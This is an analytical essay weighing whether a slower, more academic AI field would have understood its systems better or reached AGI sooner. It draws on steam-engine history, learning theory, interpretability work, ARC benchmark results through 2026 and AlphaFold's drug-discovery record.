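Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. LeCun is right that the engine came before the theory. But Carnot also needed the engines, because his question arose from them, and there is no reason to think he would have answered it sooner if Britain had built half as many.

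But although neither Newcomen nor James Watt had thermodynamics, both relied on some science. Newcomen's engine condensed steam so that air pressure pushed a piston down, and scientists had been studying air pressure and vacuums since the 1640s. Watt made his great improvement in the 1760s after measuring how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine wasted. Scientists also had plenty of time to work out the theory, because Newcomen's design remained standard for about sixty years.

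Steam engines were also dangerous, and thermodynamics did not make them safe. In 1865, about fifteen years after physicists had worked out its main laws, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. Boilers became safer mainly because engineers studied accidents, tested metals, fitted safety valves and submitted to inspections. American engineers did not agree on a standard code for building them until the 1910s. A field can therefore have a good theory and still fail to prevent disasters, or reduce disasters without much theory.

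*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses a scale of difficulty on which the steam engine stands for one of the easier levels. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. If developers only have to notice bad behaviour and train it away, he expects them to cope, much as the boiler makers did. He worries about later systems that are harder to check, because trial and error works only if people can see the errors and survive them.

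People sometimes understand a device before they build it. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they had already tested about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction, and they calculated fairly accurately how many layers a pile would need to sustain one. Their method was much like forecasting GPT-4's error from small models. But Fermi also knew which quantity determined whether a pile was dangerous, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI.

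### A slower, more theoretical field

From about 1995 to 2010, machine learning was close to the field that Hassabis and Rahimi would have liked. It was smaller and mostly academic, and its researchers were keen on proofs. It had a real theory, statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had begun in Moscow in the 1960s.

The theory explains when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Suppose the program chooses the best of M possible rules after seeing n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

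> error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.029, so the program will do at most about 3 percentage points worse on new examples. The formula also shows that when a program has too many rules to choose from, some rule will fit the training examples by luck, which can mislead the program's maker.

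For families with infinitely many rules, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of flexibility, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. This work led to support vector machines, which are another exception to LeCun's rule because the theory came before the device.

When large neural networks arrived, the guarantees became meaningless. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues, including Recht, showed this in 2017 with a simple experiment. They took a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, replaced the correct labels with random ones, and trained an ordinary network on them.

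| Labels | Training pictures right | New pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

The network had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. With the correct labels, the same network could have memorised those too, but it learned something useful instead. Any guarantee that depends only on the network's flexibility and the number of pictures must be the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the network succeeded in one and failed in the other.

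Zhang's network illustrates how badly such guarantees fail. It had about 1.65 million parameters. If each takes up 32 binary digits, M is 2 to the power of about 53 million, and the last term of the formula is roughly 19. The formula then guarantees only that the network's error rate on new pictures will be at most 1,900 percentage points higher than on its training pictures, which is no help because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

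Theorists responded later in 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy derived a guarantee that a network for reading handwritten digits would misread at most about 16% of them. It actually misread about 3%. Others have since derived meaningful guarantees for language models. But all these guarantees came after the networks had been built and had surprised researchers.

A slow, academic field did understand its systems better by all three measures, but those systems were simpler, and its theory did not carry over well to the ones that replaced them. A supporter of slower research could fairly say that researchers in 2005 could hardly have had a theory of large networks ready, because they had neither the computers nor the data to build them. LeCun would add that they turned away from the small networks they could have studied because they preferred proofs.

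### Can understanding run ahead of the systems?

Some understanding of large models came from tiny ones. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic studied transformers with only two layers and found a mechanism they called an induction head. It looks back through the text for an earlier appearance of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the next "Ada" will probably bring "Lovelace" again. In 2022 the team found similar mechanisms in much larger models, forming at about the moment in training when the models suddenly got better at using earlier parts of a text. (The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement was strong for the small models and weaker for the big ones.)

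A university could have trained those two-layer models in 2018, so the understanding gained from them could have come well before GPT-3. It didn't, mainly because hardly anyone was looking for it.

Other results need a large model because small ones don't show the behaviour being studied. In October 2025, in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey published an experiment testing whether models can report on their own internal states. He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept correctly in about a fifth of the trials, and the most capable models generally did best. The experiment couldn't have been run on GPT-2, because GPT-2 can't reliably answer a simple question.

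However, the field still has old models to explain. Anyone has been able to download the full version of GPT-2 since 2019, and nobody has a complete account of how it works. If the field had stopped at GPT-2, perhaps more researchers would have worked on explaining it, since most people prefer to study the newest model. But seven years have not been enough to explain a model that cost about $50,000 to train, so it is doubtful that a decade or two would be enough to explain each step on the way to AGI.

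Whether a slower field would understand its systems better may depend mostly on how long each type of system lasts. Companies replace their models every few months, but nearly all of those models have been transformers since 2018, and induction heads are as relevant now as when researchers found them. General findings like this still apply after a new release, but ruling out danger requires findings about what a particular model will do, and most of those don't carry over to the next model.

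### Would unused hardware pile up?

One objection to slowing down is that chips would keep improving while AI researchers waited. When the wait ended, somebody could train a far larger model all at once, and people would have no chance to get used to the models in between.

If the price of compute falls at its usual rate, the same money buys about 32 times as much compute after ten years. GPT-4 used roughly 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. A laboratory that paused for ten years could therefore increase its compute by nearly half that factor as soon as it resumed, on the same budget, and by more if it had saved its money.

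The objection is strong against a complete halt but weak against a slower pace. A field that trains somewhat bigger models each year uses better chips as they arrive, so it builds up no large reserve of unused computing power. A field with less money would also leave less hardware unused, because manufacturers would have built fewer chips for it. A race does not guarantee smooth progress either, since most of the huge growth in training compute between AlexNet and GPT-3 came from people's decisions rather than cheaper chips.

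A pause is more worrying if governments stop only training and let companies keep their chips to serve customers, because a company could switch those chips back to training almost immediately. Governments could reduce the resulting jump in training by raising a limit on it one step at a time, but they would have to agree on the steps and enforce them.

### A quiet timeline

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It describes an imaginary world in which nobody took AGI seriously. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, never talks to Bostrom or the founders of the big laboratories, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

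In this imagined world, AlexNet and the transformer still appear, and cloud companies sell language models as dull business software from about 2021. Investment grows slowly, and by 2026 the largest models match GPT-4 in size but cost only a few million dollars. Companies then notice that bigger models work much better, and by 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on chips better than those of 2024. By 2028 AI has mostly caught up with a very fast forecast for the real world, but there is far less safety research because nobody thought the models were general enough to need it.

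The author says that none of this is evidence, only a story. The story has many steps, and their probabilities multiply. One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would probably look much like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind, because computer scientists and novelists had been discussing thinking machines for decades. Another doubted that technologists would have ignored the risks for so long.

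The story also removes the people who worried about safety at the same time as it slows the early research, so it can't show that the slower pace made the field less careful. Hassabis's imaginary CERN would be slow but full of people who worry about safety. The essay is right to object, though, that extra years produce understanding only if somebody uses them to study the systems.

Academics would have used some of the extra time to study how their systems work. In 2013, about a year after AlexNet, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published a method for seeing what the layers of an image network respond to, and used it to find and correct faults in AlexNet's design. They were motivated by wanting better image recognition and didn't need to fear AGI to do this work. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind now do most of the interpretability research on the largest language models.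 Both companies are missing from this scenario, so a slower field would have had to find other people to do that research.

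## Do the best-known claims hold up?

People still repeat Chollet's two-and-a-half-year-old estimate that OpenAI had set AGI back by 5 to 10 years. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presented it as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. By then, AI systems had mastered three generations of Chollet's own tests.

His claim is about a past in which the frontier labs kept publishing their methods and the excitement over LLMs didn't draw nearly everyone into the same line of work. The outcome to measure is the date when a machine can learn something new as efficiently as a person. Nobody knows that date yet, so the best available substitute is progress on ARC.

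Chollet also told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training. He doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. Patel replied that his more optimistic friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to LLMs within a couple of years by rewarding chains of thought that led to correct answers. Chollet called this "the very hard and unobvious part".

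### Three generations of ARC

Three months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained roughly as Patel's friends described. In December 2024 its successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing, slightly above the 85% that ordinary people score. According to Willison (2024), Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models", which had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected a harder edition of the test to bring its score below 30%.

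He was right about that. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that systems like o3 managed only 1 or 2% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Knoop set up, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% at first, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The table shows what happened next. Its 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

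| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language-model entry, June 2024 | 35% | | |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 and after | 75.7% to 87.5% | 1 to 2% | |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 has two scores on the games because ARC Prize ran its strongest version, Astra, with two different sets of supporting software. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's software with the previous model's 7.8% on the standard software. Astra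 scored 62.7% on the standard software, so a fair comparison still shows a large improvement in two months. The 100% for GPT-6.2 probably also depends on OpenAI's software.

With that software, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. This casts some doubt on Chollet's claim, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently something learns, and ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

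Chollet expected a frontier model to take about a year to master ARC-AGI-3, but it took six months. Progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated", he wrote in a post quoted in a forum thread started by intenex. He also brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). But he had warned in February that scores would rise quickly if companies targeted the test, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar games.

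Practice is a poorer explanation for the mathematical results of 2026, because nobody had the answers. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs that a computer checked. Each attempt cost up to $300, and further runs cost more than $220,000. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematics is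 still a special case, because a computer can check a proof but not most real-world decisions.

### Was it an off-ramp?

Fast progress doesn't refute Chollet, because progress might have been even faster if AI research had been open. Researchers might then have built something like Astra in 2024.

The results do weaken his premise that LLMs are an off-ramp, because the systems that passed his tests were built from LLMs. Developers took models that had learned to predict text and trained them further to reason. OpenAI, the company he blamed, was the first to do this. His estimate of a 5 to 10 year delay makes sense if the field has to leave LLMs behind and take another approach, because then most of the years it spent on them are lost.

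Chollet has a reasonable defence. He had always said that making LLMs bigger would not be enough, and GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time, scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. According to The Decoder, he attributed progress to a shift in 2024 towards "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it. He described o3 as searching through possible programs, which resembles the combination of neural networks and program search he had recommended to Patel. Willison wasn't sure that o3 counted as an LLM.

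Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another long-standing critic of relying on scale, made a similar argument about Astra. As it played, Astra wrote compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that outsiders know little about how Astra works or how robust this ability is.

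Both men may be right that something was missing. But a missing ingredient causes a long delay only if researchers take a long time to find it or have to discard earlier work to use it. OpenAI released o1 eighteen months after GPT-4, and built it by adding the new training to a language model instead of starting again.

Chollet's prize gives a small sample of what open research achieved on the same problem. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered a contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a tight limit on computing, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that all the winning solutions are public. The best scored 24%, which the paper calls a new record for the contest's private puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Less than a month later, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38%, at $2.20 per puzzle. The open teams did well for the money, but they hadn't outscored the companies, and the winners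 had built on an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The entry that best supports Chollet came from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung. Her network has only 7 million parameters and works by repeatedly revising its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than several LLMs with many thousands of times as many parameters. A neglected approach ought to be able to produce striking small-scale results like this. However, the network learned only puzzles and can't do tasks such as writing a letter.

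### How long do secrets last?

Chollet's complaint about secrecy is easier to check, because rivals' release dates show roughly how long they took to catch up. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, explained its training only in general terms, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Google released a reasoning model in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a description of how it was trained. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method the same day.

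The secret therefore lasted about four months after o1 appeared. Publication clearly helped, since a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model within days of DeepSeek publishing, for about $30. But in the testable version of Chollet's claim set out earlier, companies publish within six months of a release. That deadline would have made no difference here, because OpenAI would have had until March 2025 to explain o1, two months after DeepSeek explained R1.

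Counting from the release also leaves out the time when outsiders didn't know there was anything to copy. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to o1. If OpenAI had the main idea behind o1 by then, other researchers waited at least 14 months for a full public account of how to use it.

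Open-weight models give a broader measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The gap can be longer still on new kinds of task. In ARC Prize's results, DeepSeek's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 5.8% in October 2026, below OpenAI's July score.

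These lags can overstate the effect of secrecy, because the companies behind open models usually have fewer chips. They can also understate it, because a developer can train a model on a rival's answers and match its scores without learning how the rival did it. The lags don't count ideas that a company never used in a product, or failed experiments that other companies then repeated. They measure only the gap between developers, so they don't show how fast the leaders would have progressed with more help.

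### Three estimates of the delay

A rough estimate needs a definite milestone, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is the closest to what Chollet cares about. GPT-4 came out 42 months earlier, in March 2023. Suppose that from then on the labs had published each important result as soon as they had it, and that LLMs had drawn in less of the field's money and effort. Three quantities then determine how much sooner or later somebody would have matched Astra's result.

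The first estimate is of the time lost to secrecy. The low case assumes that the reasoning method was the only secret that mattered, that keeping it secret delayed other groups by the four months between o1 and R1, and that those groups would have done half of the work at the frontier. This gives a loss of two months. The middle case instead uses the 14 months between the report about Q* and R1, which gives seven. The high case applies a 30% loss, the top of Williams's range for Celera's genes, to all 42 months, which gives about 13.

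The next quantity is the time lost because too few people explored other directions. In the low case it is zero, because no other approach would have produced results sooner. In the middle case, a more varied field would have found the reasoning method in March 2024, six months before OpenAI released it. This is plausible because the method wasn't expensive: DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. In the high case, somebody would have found it 18 months before OpenAI's release, in the month that GPT-4 came out.

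The rush into LLMs also brought money, and the time that money saved has to be subtracted. Training compute doubled about every six months, so labs with a quarter as much would have reached any given scale a year later. The low case assumes this is what would have happened without the rush. The middle case assumes half as much compute, or a six-month delay, and the high case assumes the money would have come anyway.

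| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to secrecy | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Lost to neglect of other directions | 0 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Gained from extra money | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Net delay | −10 months | 7 months | 31 months |

The present arrangement brought the milestone forward by ten months in the low case and delayed it by a little over two and a half years in the high case. Secrecy alone accounts for a year of delay only in the high case. The inputs are guesses within limits that the evidence suggests, and adding them together is crude, since secrecy would have had less time to slow a field that found the reasoning method earlier. The middle figure is small enough that the true effect could easily have been either a speed-up or a delay.

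### What would make it five years?

No choice of numbers in that table can produce a five-year delay. Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4, so even a field that had matched Astra the day after GPT-4 came out would have saved no more time than that.

Counting from an earlier date makes the claim only a little more plausible. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, a little over six years before Astra. To save five of those years, an open field would have had to match Astra by September 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3. It would have had to progress almost five times as fast as the real field did, using the chips available in 2021.

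But Chollet was talking about AGI, and a later milestone allows for a longer delay. Suppose AGI in his sense arrives in March 2031, eight years after GPT-4. A five-year delay would then mean that a better-organised field could have reached it in three years, so secrecy and crowding would have cut the field's speed by five-eighths for the whole period. If AGI arrives before March 2028, a delay of five years since GPT-4 is impossible.

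The claim could still turn out to be true, but systems built on language models would have to stall well short of AGI, despite their progress over the past two years, and another approach would have to succeed while owing little to the work on LLMs. Researchers would also have to show that this approach was within reach in about 2023, and that openness or a calmer field would have led people to it. Chollet is trying to supply part of that evidence. In January 2025 he and Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory that works on combining program search with neural networks. If Ndea builds a system that learns as broadly as a person, using ideas and computers that were available in 2023, his estimate will look much more plausible than it does now.

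### Would more years in the lab have cured cancer?

Hassabis makes two claims, and different evidence bears on each. The first is that keeping AI in the lab for longer would have produced more tools like AlphaFold and perhaps a cure for cancer. The second is that a slower approach to AGI would have given scientists time to understand each step.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that a program built for one purpose can be very valuable. DeepMind began the work in 2016, and by 2020 the program could predict many protein structures about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. The company published the method and code in 2021, and a year later it released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures by experiment in the previous half century. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computing used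 to train a modern LLM.

Few scientific problems suit AI as well as predicting protein structures. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had spent decades filling, and a regular contest held since 1994 gave researchers an agreed way to score their predictions. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and researchers have no comparable collection of examples showing which treatment will work in which patient. More time in the lab would not by itself have created one.

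Researchers outside the race could also build such tools. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 chemistry prize with Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper. Baker's group published its own structure-prediction program in 2021, after seeing DeepMind outline its approach, and a leading program for designing new proteins in 2023. So at least some of the tools Hassabis wanted did appear, and they would have appeared whatever Google did about chatbots.

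DeepMind's priorities did change. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that projects to improve Google's Gemini models had been getting preference within the laboratory for data and computing power. That supports Hassabis's regret, since some of the people and chips used for Gemini might otherwise have gone to science. But the laboratory kept producing scientific tools. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and in June 2025 it published AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The race probably kept some other scientific tools from being built, but nobody has a good way to count them.

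### Trials take as long as they take

Even excellent tools could not have produced a cure by now. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from first trial in people to approval. Only about 8% of all drugs that entered trials, and about 5% of cancer drugs, were approved.

Suppose Google had ignored ChatGPT in November 2022, and DeepMind's scientists had found an excellent cancer drug within 18 months. It would have entered trials in mid-2024 and, at the average pace, reached patients in late 2034. Regulators can move faster when a cancer drug works very well, but even if the process took only five years, the drug would not have reached patients until 2029.

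AI does seem to shorten the work that comes before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine began using it in 2019 to find both a target and a drug for a lung disease, and took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for testing. But the first published evidence that the drug might help patients came only in June 2025, from a trial with 71 people, and larger trials still had to follow. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines. He had hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

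The harder problem is that most drugs fail because they don't help patients enough. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, much the same as for other drugs. Only about ten drugs had got that far, so the rate could change. But it fits what AlphaFold does, which is predict a protein's shape. Knowing the shape helps a chemist design a molecule to block the protein, but doesn't show whether blocking it will help patients.

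Hassabis was thinking of a decade or two, which is long enough for many trials to finish. But over that period, his alternative has to be compared with the scientific work of general-purpose models, which would have come much later if AI had stayed in the lab. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 had shown signs of binding to all five targets it tried. About 11% of the designs worked, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose among the candidates, so the general model did not replace tools like AlphaFold. It made them easier to use, and the two kinds of AI may achieve more together than either would alone.

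### Benefits without care, and care without benefits

AlphaFold is no evidence for the other half of Hassabis's claim, that extra years would have produced a better understanding of how AI systems work. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold reaches its predictions, but biologists use it anyway because it gives a confidence score for each part of a structure and they can check the important parts by experiment. An AI agent that acts on its own in the world is much harder to check in advance, so people have more reason to understand it.

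The two halves also require different policies. AlphaFold took a small team a few years and needed little computing, so a government or charity that wants more tools like it could pay for them without slowing anyone else's work. Delaying AGI by ten or twenty years would sacrifice far more, including whatever general-purpose models would have contributed to medicine. Only the danger of building such systems before anyone understands them could justify that delay.
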